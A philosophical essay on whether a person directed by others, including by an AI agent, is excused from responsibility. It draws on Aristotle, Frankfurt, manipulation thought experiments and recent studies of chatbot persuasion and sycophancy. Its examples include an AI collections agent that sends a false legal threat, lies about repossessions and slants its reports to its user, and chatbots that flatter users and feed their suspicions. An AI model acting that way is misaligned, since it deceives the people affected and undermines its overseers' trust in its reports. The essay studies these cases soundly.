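A hammer cannot be responsible for anything, whether or not somebody is directing it. A police dog is no more to blame for a bite it gives while roaming loose than for one its handler ordered. A person normally can be responsible, so the argument that she isn't responsible has to explain what she lost when others directed her. The obvious answer is that she did not act of her own will, but we know only that others partly moved her to act, which is far from enough to show that.

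### Wind, storms and tyrants

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counts an act as forced only if its origin lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing to it, as when a man is carried off by the wind or by people who have him in their power. The employer's order did not force the office manager in this sense, because she connected the agent to the firm's accounts and typed its instructions herself. Her employer would have forced her if he had seized her hand and pressed the keys with her fingers.

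Aristotle finds two other cases harder. In one, a sailor throws goods overboard in a storm to save himself and his crew. In the other, a tyrant holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless he does something shameful. Nobody would choose either act for its own sake, but a sensible person might choose it in those circumstances. Aristotle calls such acts mixed and thinks they are more like voluntary acts, because the person moves his own limbs and could refrain.

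Aristotle thinks blame still depends on what the man did and what he gained by it. People sometimes praise a man who endures something shameful for a great good, and blame one who endures it for a trifle. They pardon a man who acted under pressure that no one could withstand. But there are acts that a person should die rather than commit. In a play by Euripides, Alcmaeon kills his mother, and Aristotle finds the things that supposedly forced him to do it absurd.

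So the sailor has to defend himself by arguing that throwing the goods overboard was the right thing to do, because he threw them, not the storm. He still owes their owner an explanation, as the paramedic who smashed the car window did, and it won't be good enough if the sea was merely choppy. The office manager's act is mixed in the same way. She chose to hand over the letters, but only to keep her job, and whether that excuses her depends on how bad it was to hand them over.

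Aristotle also considers the claim that pleasant and noble things force people from outside. He replies that every act would then be forced, because people do everything for the sake of such things. He adds that it is absurd to take credit for one's noble acts while blaming pleasure for one's shameful ones.

The argument about instruments has the same fault. The employer may have ordered the change because his bank was pressing him to collect his debts, and the bank's manager may have had instructions from head office. Nearly everyone acts partly because of what other people have ordered, offered or taught them. If that were enough to pass responsibility on, each person would pass it to the next and no one would be responsible. The café owner would then have no more right to blame the employer than to blame the office manager.

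### When "I had no choice" is an excuse

The office manager may say that she had no choice. On one standard view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a person is responsible only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt denied this in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which asks why a threat excuses the person who gives in to it.

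Jones decides to do something for reasons of his own. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does. If Jones is so stubborn that he always does what he has decided to do, the threat had no effect on him and doesn't excuse him. If the threat terrified him so much that he forgot his decision and acted from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act, though he may still be responsible for his earlier decision.

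Jones might also be a more ordinary man who takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but who acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been if nobody had threatened him, because the threat did not move him to act.

A critic can object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt answers by introducing Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and is very good at telling what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it by any means necessary, such as a potion, hypnosis, or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done anything else, yet it seems unreasonable to excuse him, because Black played no part in what happened. Frankfurt concludes that a person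 is not responsible for an act if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

Suppose the office manager was sick of chasing debts and had already decided to give the job to the agent when her employer ordered her to do so. He would have fired her if she had refused. But if she acted on her own decision, his order does not excuse her, even though she had no choice. People's motives are seldom this easy to separate, as Frankfurt admits. But in the actual case she had asked to keep writing the letters, which is good evidence that she gave the job to the agent because of the order.

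Frankfurt and Aristotle disagree about coercion less than they seem to. Frankfurt reports general agreement that people who have been coerced are not responsible for what they did, while Aristotle considers most such acts closer to voluntary ones. But the threats in Frankfurt's examples are so harsh that any reasonable person would give in, and Aristotle would often pardon or even praise someone who did. Losing an office job is a milder penalty. A reasonable person might accept it to avoid helping to cheat a customer, but probably not to avoid using a new piece of software.

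### A will of one's own

Aristotle looks for the origin of an act inside the person, but some of a person's desires hardly seem to be her own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) tries to explain how these differ from the desires that are. He uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. People also have desires about their desires. For example, an easily distracted man may want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition and thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person.

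Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts who can't resist their cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it, so when he takes the drug, he can say that he was moved by a force other than his own. The "wanton" addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act. Frankfurt also counts animals and very young children as wantons. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade. The craving would move him whatever he thought of it, so his will is not free in Frankfurt's sense. But because he wants the craving to move him, he takes the drug of his own free will and may be responsible for taking it.

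On this account, the office manager's will could still be her own even though she disliked the arrangement. She was moved by her desire to keep her job, and she probably wanted that desire to win, since on reflection she would rather put up with the agent than lose her income. That makes her reluctant rather than unwilling in the way the addict is. She would be more like the addict if she had firmly resolved to refuse, but was so afraid when she faced her employer that she agreed. People do sometimes obey in that way, and they have a better claim than she does to have acted against their own will.

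A difficulty for Frankfurt is that other people can tamper with what someone endorses as well as what she desires. Cyr, in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes a student named Beth who has plenty of friends and hobbies. Her professor thinks she should do nothing but study and, after failing to persuade her, has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her. Beth is surprised that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the two, stays at home, and offends her friends. She wants to study and is happy to be moved by that desire, so she passes Frankfurt's test, but many people think she isn't responsible for missing the trip.

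Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control requires that the process behind an act be responsive to reasons and be the person's own. In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book, they argue that whether the process is the person's own depends on the person's past as well as their state of mind when acting.

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, summarises how a process becomes someone's own. As people grow up, they come to believe that their choices and movements change the world, and that others can fairly praise or blame them for this. By acquiring these beliefs, they make their ordinary ways of deciding their own. Fischer calls this "taking responsibility", by which he means a gradual part of moral education, not the later act of making oneself answerable for an accident. Beth went through this education too, but it presumably didn't cover what the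 neuroscientists did to her.

The office manager weighed her doubts about the agent against her need to pay rent, and decided to obey. She makes most of her decisions this way. Her employer gave her a new reason to consider, but he didn't change how she weighs her reasons.

Although the account depends partly on how a person sees herself, employees probably can't escape responsibility by seeing themselves as instruments of their firm. Many do see themselves this way at work, and feel that nobody could fairly blame them for carrying out the firm's wishes. If responsibility required seeing oneself as a fair target of blame, sincerely holding that view might be enough to escape it. The best reply is probably that someone who has made her practical reasoning her own can't disown it at work, because she uses the same reasoning there as at home, where she knows that other people can blame her.

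### Plum, Sally and Ernie

Beth's story is a manipulation case, a thought experiment in which someone secretly makes another person form the will she acts on. Philosophers have invented many of these, mostly to find out whether anyone could be responsible in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists believe that people could be. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr discuss three well-known cases that critics have used against compatibilism.

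Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who can alter Professor Plum's brain by remote control. Just before Plum starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill a person called White. Plum kills White, which he wouldn't have done if they had left him alone. He still responds to reasons and endorses what he does.

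In a thought experiment by Alfred Mele, Sweet Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth when she goes to bed. During the night, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer who deliberately trained himself to enjoy cruelty without misgivings, but leave her memory intact. In the morning, she is astonished to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George. She examines the desire, finds that it fits her values, sees no good reason not to act on it if she can get away with it, and kills him that afternoon.

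In Mele's other case, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she can work out how to make a zygote that will grow into a man who will bring it about. She makes the zygote, and thirty years later the man, Ernie, does what she planned.

The first premise of the manipulation argument is that a person manipulated into an act isn't responsible for it. The second is that this person doesn't differ, in any way that matters to responsibility, from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. If both premises are true, nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything.

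This conclusion would not help the office manager. If it excused her, it would also excuse her employer, since he could not have done anything except give the order. To pass her responsibility on to him, she would have to show that she resembles Plum or Sally in some way that he doesn't. The replies to the argument help to show whether she does.

Some compatibilists deny that the victims are innocent. De Marco and Cyr quote Frankfurt, who holds that it makes no difference where the conditions that lead a person to choose came from. He is therefore committed to blaming Sally, which many people find hard to accept. Others try to explain why people are reluctant to blame her. Fischer suggests that people notice Sally's loss of autonomy and mistake it for a loss of responsibility. People may also see how wicked the manipulators are and wrongly infer that the victim can't be to blame too.

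Michael McKenna, another compatibilist, runs Pereboom's argument in reverse. Pereboom tells Plum's story in four versions. In one, the neuroscientists press their button; in another, they program him in advance; in a third, he grows up in a society that teaches him to be egoistic; and in the last, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. Pereboom starts with the button, where Plum seems innocent, and argues that each version is too similar to the one before it for the verdict to change. McKenna starts with the ordinary man. He argues that an open-minded person wouldn't yet have decided whether this man is responsible, and that if the versions are as similar as Pereboom says, she should keep an open mind about the button too. McKenna also points to real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, whose values change radically without their foreseeing or controlling it.

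The case in which Plum grows up among egoists is the closest to what happens in an office. A firm that rewards ruthless debt collectors for twenty years may well make its staff more ruthless. We might feel some sympathy for a collector who started there at eighteen, but few of us would think he bears no responsibility for the threats he makes.

Other compatibilists accept that the victims aren't responsible and try to explain how they differ from ordinary people. On one view, the difference is their relation to the manipulator. This view would help the office manager's case, because she too was carrying out someone else's plan. But De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house at night and changes her in the same way. She then kills her neighbour. Natalie has no manipulator, so if she isn't responsible for the killing,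 the manipulator can't be what excuses Sally.

On another view, the victims are different because somebody or something bypassed their capacities. The psychologists didn't offer Sally any reasons to be cruel, and she had no opportunity to consider whether to become so. This view also explains Natalie's case and fits Paru's, which De Marco and Cyr adapt from Mele and set in a universe that isn't deterministic. After the same treatment as Sally, Paru may kill one of her twin neighbours, kill the other, or lose consciousness, and nothing in the past settles which. She kills one of them, and many people would still excuse her.

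Ernie is the difficult case for this view, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. Defenders can say that Ernie is responsible and Sally isn't, and De Marco and Cyr note that people who excuse some victims often hold others responsible. This seems reasonable, because Ernie has had thirty years to learn, reflect and change his mind, as other people do, whereas Sally's values are a few hours old and she had no say in them.

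If bypassing excuses Sally, that excuse doesn't apply to the office manager. An order, a threat or an offer of money influences a person by giving her something to think about, and she thinks about it with the capacities she already has. Even someone who would excuse Plum, Sally and Ernie still has to show that a conversation with an employer is like what happened to at least one of them.

### Less responsible without being excused

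On an intermediate view, manipulation reduces people's responsibility without removing it. De Marco and Cyr report two versions of this view. McKenna has argued that a victim like Sally is just as responsible for what she does after the manipulation as a similar person who wasn't manipulated, but is responsible for fewer things. Chuck is responsible both for the murder he commits and for having made himself a murderer, while Sally is responsible only for the murder she commits, because the psychologists are responsible for her character.

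Others think that she is less to blame for the act itself. Cyr has argued that compatibilists must accept this in certain cases where someone changes an adult's values. Montminy and Tinney argue in more detail that a person is less to blame when doing the right thing is harder for them. After the neuroscientists have pressed their button, Plum refrains from killing in only a small proportion of the situations close to his own in which he could kill somebody for personal gain. Refraining is therefore harder for him than for most people, which makes him less to blame when he kills.

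Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Chuck would also refrain in very few such situations. He worked hard to become cruel, and it would be strange if he deserved less blame because he succeeded. How the difficulty arose seems to matter. Chuck is responsible for making it hard for himself to refrain, just as Dan, the drunk driver, was responsible for his slow reflexes, but other people made it hard for Plum.

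This fits the office manager better than anything in the manipulation cases. Her employer made it hard for her to refuse, and she did nothing to bring that about. How hard it was depends on facts about her life that have little to do with the agent. If she had a year's savings and a job offer from another firm, she would have risked only an unpleasant afternoon by refusing. If she was a month behind with her rent, she would have risked her home. She acts of her own will in both cases but deserves less blame in the second.

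Praise may work differently from blame. Suppose the psychologists had instead given Chuck the values of Sweet Sally, and he spent the next day doing charitable work. Some philosophers, including Dana Nelkin, would give him credit because they think responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which he now has. Many other people would give him as little credit as they give Sally blame. Their reaction suggests that responsibility depends on whose values a person is acting on, and not only on whether she is able to act well.

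### Two ways to kill Mouzone

Frankfurt had already argued, in a footnote to his paper on the will, that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. By the same reasoning, the employer's blame for giving the order need not reduce the office manager's. In Frankfurt's example, two people who don't know about each other flick two switches at the same moment, and either switch would have been enough to turn on a light. He says that each is fully responsible for the light's going on, though neither is solely responsible. He thinks the same could be true of a willing addict and a person who deliberately made him an addict.

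Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, defends a bolder version of the idea with two cases, using characters loosely based on those in the television series *The Wire*. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He shoots at Mouzone, knowing that the shot has an 80% chance of killing him, and Mouzone dies.

In the other case, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, while Omar believes that the death was an accident. Stringer also knows what Omar is like, and that if Omar hears the truth, there is an 80% chance that he will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Stringer tells Omar the truth in order to get Mouzone killed. Omar wants revenge but could resist the desire. He freely decides to kill Mouzone, finds him, and shoots him dead.

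Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both cases. People directly control only their decisions and bodily movements. With the gun, Stringer moves his finger, and with Omar, he moves his lips and tongue. A person is also responsible for the result of a movement if it comes about in roughly the way the person intended and foresaw, as it did in both cases. The difference is that Omar is fully to blame as well, whereas the gun isn't responsible for anything. By "fully", Blomberg means without an excuse, and in proportion to the badness that the person intended and foresaw.

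If this is right, the argument about instruments rests on the mistaken assumption that one person can become responsible for an act only if another stops being responsible for it. Stringer used Omar, and in that sense Omar was his instrument, but Omar is still responsible for what he did.

One objection comes from the autonomy doctrine in law, which says that when a sane adult freely and knowingly chooses to commit a crime, that choice breaks the connection between the crime and whoever prompted it. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would punish Stringer for telling Omar the truth. But courts can seldom be sure what someone like Stringer foresaw or intended, so the doctrine may be a good policy for them even if it doesn't hold for moral blame.

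Another objection is that free people are too unpredictable to use as a murder weapon. Omar, for example, might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg replies that a long and delicate chain of causes doesn't excuse somebody who knows how it will end. Someone who builds an absurdly complicated machine to kill his victim is still a murderer. The philosopher David Lewis held that anyone who can predict a chain of causes well enough can use it to kill.

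Blomberg's argument relies on the large assumption that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck. Someone who thinks we are responsible only for what we directly control will reject this assumption, but would then have to say that Stringer isn't responsible for Mouzone's death even when he shoots him.

Blomberg also describes a case in which Stringer lies to Omar, fabricating evidence that Mouzone, who has killed nobody, murdered the person Omar loved. Omar kills Mouzone. Omar may be less to blame than he was when Stringer told him the truth. But Blomberg, like Kiener, who borrowed the point from Zimmerman, denies that there is a fixed amount of blame to share out, so the blame Omar loses does not pass to Stringer. Stringer wanted the same death and foresaw it equally well in both versions, so he is equally to blame in both, whether or not Omar is.

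Omar and Stringer are each responsible for what they themselves intended and could foresee. If Omar kills Mouzone with a cruelty that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer isn't to blame for the cruelty. This matters for the office manager, because neither she nor her employer wanted the café owner to receive a false threat. Blomberg thinks that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrong can be partly to blame for it. On this view, the employer may be partly to blame if he gave no thought to the risk, and so may the office manager. His blame doesn't have to reduce hers, though how they should divide the resulting duties and costs is a separate question.

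### What the order covered

Philosophers disagree about why giving an order makes someone responsible for what another person does. *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg 2024) discusses Saba Bazargan-Forward's view that a person who decides what another will do can be accountable for the wrongful purpose of the other's act. Blomberg thinks authority matters because it allows the person giving the order to foresee what will happen. A gang leader who tells a subordinate to kill somebody is responsible on either view. The office manager's employer had no wrongful purpose, since he only wanted his customers to pay what they owed. If he is to blame, it is for the risk he told her to take.

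He ordered her to use the agent and refused to let her write the letters herself, but as far as we know, he said nothing about whether she should approve the agent's emails before they went out. If she could have switched on approval, or set up a filter for any mention of the police, the order doesn't excuse her failure to do so. She would have an excuse if he had forbidden such checks, or had given her so much other work that she had no time to read the emails. An employee who says she was following orders has to point to an order that covered what she did.

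She could also reasonably trust him to some extent. Employees who are given a new tool often assume that somebody has checked that it is safe, and they are usually right to. But if she knew that the agent had lied about repossessing a customer's ovens, she could no longer reasonably assume this, and she should at least have told her employer and asked for permission to check the emails. If he had refused and told her to carry on, she would have had to choose between her job and the risk that the agent would frighten another customer. Few people would blame her harshly for keeping the job while she looked for another one.

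The worse an act is, the less a threat excuses it. If her employer had threatened to fire her unless she wrote the false police report into an email herself, she would have known exactly what she was doing to the café owner. She might still deserve some sympathy for fearing the loss of her income, and she would be less to blame than someone who did it for fun. But frightening a man with a lie is bad enough that she should have refused, unless she stood to lose far more than most jobs are worth.

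Suppose he had offered her a $2,000 bonus instead. Aristotle refused to count this sort of attraction as force, and the money would usually be no excuse. It might even make things worse, because payment would be her only justification for taking the risk. An offer looks more like a threat when the person badly needs the money, for example to pay for a child's medicine. But then her need counts in her favour, and it would count just as much if she had found the work herself, without pressure from anyone.

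Deceit is different because it affects what a person knows. Aristotle holds that people act involuntarily if they are ignorant of the particular circumstances of their action and regret it afterwards. For example, a man may wrongly think that his spear has a button on its point, or he may kill someone with a drink he gave to save their life. Aristotle doesn't excuse ignorance that comes from carelessness.

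Suppose the supplier had warned the employer that the agent sometimes invented legal threats, but the employer told the office manager that it had passed every test. Like the man with the spear, she would have been mistaken about what she was using. If she had no reason to doubt her employer, she is not to blame for the threat, and he is to blame for exposing the customers to a danger he knew about and hid.

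Not every lie would excuse her so completely. Omar was wrong about who had killed the person he loved, but he knew he was shooting a man. She would have been in a similar position if her employer had told her that the café owner was a crook who had cheated three other suppliers, and she had then written the threat herself. She would have been wrong about the owner's character, but she would have known that the police report was a lie.

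## What if the AI system has influenced the person directing it?

Suppose now that the pressure on the office manager came from the AI agent rather than from an employer. Over several weeks, the agent reported that gentle reminders were failing, which persuaded her to tell it to "be firm". Soon afterwards, it sent the café owner the false threat.

The tool model assumes that influence runs from the user to the tool, but here it also runs from the tool to the user. The manager's instruction shapes what the agent does, the agent reports the results, and she reads the report before giving her next instruction. If someone had suggested on the first day that the firm put heavy pressure on its customers, she might have refused. But if each report shifts her view only a little, she can arrive at the same policy in eight weeks without making a decision that feels important.

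Human assistants also talk their managers into foolish things, but a human assistant can then share the blame, which a minimal agent can't. The agent's influence on its manager is also awkward because most of what the manager knows about the agent's performance comes from the agent.

### Extended by a device, or working beside it

A taxi driver who always uses a navigation app gets around the city very well, but she could hardly find her way without it. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, use her as an example of someone with an "AI-extender", a device that does a substantial part of its user's thinking. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a device E, and A+E for a group in which the two act together. An extender isn't autonomous by itself, although the person and the device together are, so a delivery robot that finds its own way isn't an extender.

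The collections agent is like the robot when it writes to customers while the manager does other work. It is like the app when she uses its reports to decide how strict to be, because it is then doing some of her thinking.

On their account, whether this makes her less responsible depends on three conditions. A moral agent must be able to choose freely, able to use moral reasons to deliberate about what she ought to do, and motivated and able to act on that deliberation. People have these capacities to different degrees, and may have them in some situations but not others, so a device can strengthen or weaken them.

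The examples are hypothetical, though much of the technology exists. Mari's borderline personality disorder is so severe that she can't choose freely until she wears a shirt that helps her control her impulses. Riku can't read other people's emotions and often doesn't notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that recognises expressions and tones of voice lets him take their feelings into account. Lisa, who is depressed, knows what she ought to do but can't bring herself to do it, and her device gives her chemicals that restore her motivation. With these devices, all three become responsible for conduct that others would previously have excused.

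Other devices have the opposite effect. Reko's app plans his days, drafts his messages and sometimes advises him to drop a task, until he no longer feels in charge of his decisions. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes shows him vivid scenes that never happened, and he begins to act on false beliefs about the people around him. Sari, tired of the effort of being good, hands her difficult moral decisions to a "moral enhancer" and gradually loses the motivation to do right, because its prompts don't feel like her own.

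Telakivi and colleagues conclude that each of these three has lost one of the capacities for moral agency. That seems too quick in Reko's case. A company director whose secretary runs her diary also makes few decisions about her day, but nobody would excuse her for missing her son's birthday, because she could overrule the secretary. The conclusion would hold for Reko only if he had lost the ability to overrule his app, not just the habit of doing so. Jari may reason as well as he ever did, but from false premises. If so, his excuse is ignorance, like that of Aristotle's man who thought his spear had a button on it. Sari does lose a capacity, but she bought the device to avoid making an effort.

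People tend to see Riku's helmet as part of him and Reko's app as an outside force that keeps him from acting as himself. Telakivi and colleagues defend this difference by suggesting that whatever helps make someone a moral agent is part of that agent. But this rule would let a user take credit for her good decisions and blame the device for her bad ones. A safer test is whether she could still choose, deliberate and act on her conclusions at the time, wherever we draw the line between her and the device.

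By that test, the office manager remained a moral agent throughout, because she thought about what was in the reports. Any excuse she has must come from a fault in the reports.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

The person directing the agent might say that it manipulated her. On the most familiar accounts, manipulation requires the manipulator to have an intention or an attitude, and it is hard to say whose intention it would be.

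*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a story about social media. Alice scrolls through photos of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. An advertisement for concert tickets appears, and she buys two. A learning algorithm chose the order of the posts because it had found that users like Alice often click on such advertisements after seeing such photos. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, and perhaps nobody who works there foresaw what the algorithm would do to Alice. The algorithm has a goal in the thin sense that minimal agents do, but it is much more doubtful that it intends to lead her away from good reasoning.

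If manipulation didn't require any intention, too much would count as manipulation. Suppose that instead of the advertisement, Alice gets a message from her friend Brandon, who doesn't know how she is feeling and asks her to the same concert. Her decision might be just as poor, but Brandon hasn't manipulated her.

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, by Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, tries to separate the two cases without relying on intentions. As Graff quotes the proposal, a behaviour counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have the influence in question. Brandon would have sent his message whatever mood Alice was in, whereas the algorithm showed her the photos before the advertisement because that order works. Graff objects that people often can't explain why a complex learning system produced a particular output. The objection is less serious when we know what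 the system's makers rewarded in training, since that can explain a general tendency. But it applies to the collections agent, which may have slanted its reports because slanted reports had won users' approval in training, or may just have miscounted.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk starts from the person who has been influenced. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Klenk points out that Othello's belief would be just as manipulated if Iago had been a cyborg. It would still be manipulated if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, because the problem is how Othello came to believe it. If a bad dream had caused the same belief, the belief would be tragic but not manipulated. Klenk concludes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whether or not anyone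 intended the injustice.

Klenk considers manipulation a kind of negligence. A manipulator chooses a way of influencing people because it is effective, without caring whether it reveals reasons to them. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a short presentation of this "indifference view", extends it to designs that have a certain function even if nobody intended the result. A chatbot that tells users whatever they like to hear could be manipulative in this sense, even when what it says is true.

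Graff leaves open whether such influence is manipulation and asks instead how it affects people's autonomy, meaning their ability to make their own choices and shape their own lives. On this view, an online influence is wrongful, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could have refrained. Nobody has to prove that a particular person lost her autonomy, just as we can condemn a landlord for exposing tenants to asbestos without knowing who will get cancer.

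Autonomy in Graff's sense requires that people can act for good reasons and that their decisions fit their wider commitments and plans. Both conditions are matters of degree. If Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French, a feed that repeatedly tempted her to go to concerts would make her less autonomous, even though going to a concert is reasonable.

These accounts mostly explain what is wrong with an influence, which doesn't settle whether the person influenced has an excuse. Klenk allows that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. Othello believed a lie, but he is still a murderer, because infidelity doesn't justify killing anyone. And someone can have an excuse when nobody has manipulated her, as the case of Natalie and the storm suggested. So the office manager has to show that her agent's influence, whether or not it was manipulative, left her without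 knowledge she needed or less able to respond to reasons.

### How much do AI systems move people?

By 2026, researchers had good evidence that conversations with AI systems change what people think, but less evidence that they change their behavior.

In an experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot tried to lower ratings that were above the midpoint of the scale and raise those below it.

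Forty-seven participants returned about two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for strictness, which applied to only 26 of them, the average had risen from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other scenarios didn't change significantly. Taking both directions together, the difference between the two chatbots was small at first, with Cohen's *d* of 0.18, and 0.41 at the follow-up. (Cohen's *d* compares a difference with the spread of the scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.)

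Some of the change in ratings might not be due to the chatbot's persuasion, because it always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. The comparison scenarios wouldn't have shown much drift because their average rating was already near the middle, although Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. They also infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them. Also, someone whose rating moves from 7.5 to 6.8 still thinks the act is wrong.

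Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied flattery. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, the forum had voted that they were. The models nonetheless endorsed what the person had done in 51% of cases on average. (The models included GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently.)

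Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined conflicts were two to three times as large. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, which made no significant difference. Participants trusted the flattering replies more.

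These are people's stated intentions to apologise, and they may not have acted on them. In the imagined conflicts, part of the difference may come from the critical replies making people feel more in the wrong than they would have without any advice. But the sample is large, and the live conversations were close to how people use chatbots.

The best source on real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and checked the ratings against human ones. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared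 in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those on software.

Some users repeatedly asked for verdicts, such as whether a partner was manipulative, and accepted the answers without showing any reasoning of their own. Others asked for complete messages and seem to have sent them word for word. Conversations that distorted beliefs usually escalated as the user sought confirmation, the chatbot gave it, and the user built on it. This is much the same loop as the office manager's. The chatbot rarely fabricated things outright.

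People can hand over a judgement without losing the ability to judge, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential effects. They found signs that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, though they think the true figure is probably higher because many people never come back to complain. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot later wrote things like "it wasn't me". These remarks are serious evidence of how the users felt, but people also say this about letters they wrote themselves in anger and later regretted.

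A change of mind may even be an improvement. Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and nobody would say that they had lost their own will. None of these studies tested whether an AI system had weakened people's responsiveness to reasons. To do that, researchers would have to give participants a good reason to change course afterwards and see whether they responded. For example, they could tell participants in a flattery experiment that the other person was badly hurt, and count how many then apologised.

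### Reasons, slanted reasons and a user in crisis

If an AI system influences someone by giving her reasons she can check, that influence doesn't excuse her at all. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether he may keep a tenant's deposit to pay for repainting. The chatbot explains what the lease says about wear and tear and quotes the clause, which he reads before deciding. He is as responsible for the decision as if he had read the lease without the chatbot. People also seem to notice whether advice comes with good reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that Landes and colleagues found people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when its justification was bad.

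A system that hides or slants its reasons can give its user the excuse of ignorance. The excuse is weaker if the user could and should have found out the rest. Slanting can be harder to detect than lying, because every sentence may be true. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. But a man who has quarrelled with his sister already knows that she has a point of view. He could have supplied what the chatbot left out, so the omission excuses him very little. He would have a better excuse if the chatbot had left out a fact only it had access to.

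A user in crisis may have a different kind of excuse. Suppose a man whose restaurant is failing has hardly slept for weeks and asks a chatbot every night whether his business partner is stealing from him. The chatbot has no evidence, but it agrees that each late delivery and unanswered message could be a sign of theft. Eventually it drafts a letter accusing her of stealing, and he sends it to her family. Sharma and colleagues found chatbots confirming users' stories of persecution in this way over dozens of exchanges, and saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations.

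This is close to online manipulation, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines as covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. Whether or not anyone intended to exploit the man, his excuse depends on whether he could still respond to reasons. If he would have put the letter away after a friend showed him the accounts, then he could, and he is to blame for not asking anyone before he sent it, though less than a rested man would be. If by then he would have taken the accounts as further proof of the plot, he may not be to blame for the letter at all. He still owes his partner an apology and a correction when he recovers.

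Exhaustion alone might have brought him to the same point. The chatbot contributed by agreeing with him every night, when another person would probably have got tired of the subject or told him to go to bed.

### Knowing the risk beforehand

Telakivi and colleagues suggest that we should judge people like Reko and Jari by whether they chose to use the device and knew the risks. This is derivative responsibility again, as with the driver who knew she had epilepsy. Someone who knows that chatbots flatter users and asks one whether to cut off his sister seems to be in a similar position.

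The comparison works only if he could foresee the right sort of harm. A person who knows that chatbots "make mistakes" might check dates and figures, but he wouldn't learn from this that a conversation could leave him more convinced that he was right. The choice to use the system must also have been fairly free. Telakivi and colleagues point out that such devices become harder to avoid as society relies on them more, and harder to give up once a person's own skills have faded. An employee whose firm does all its planning through an AI system has chosen to use it only in a rather weak sense.

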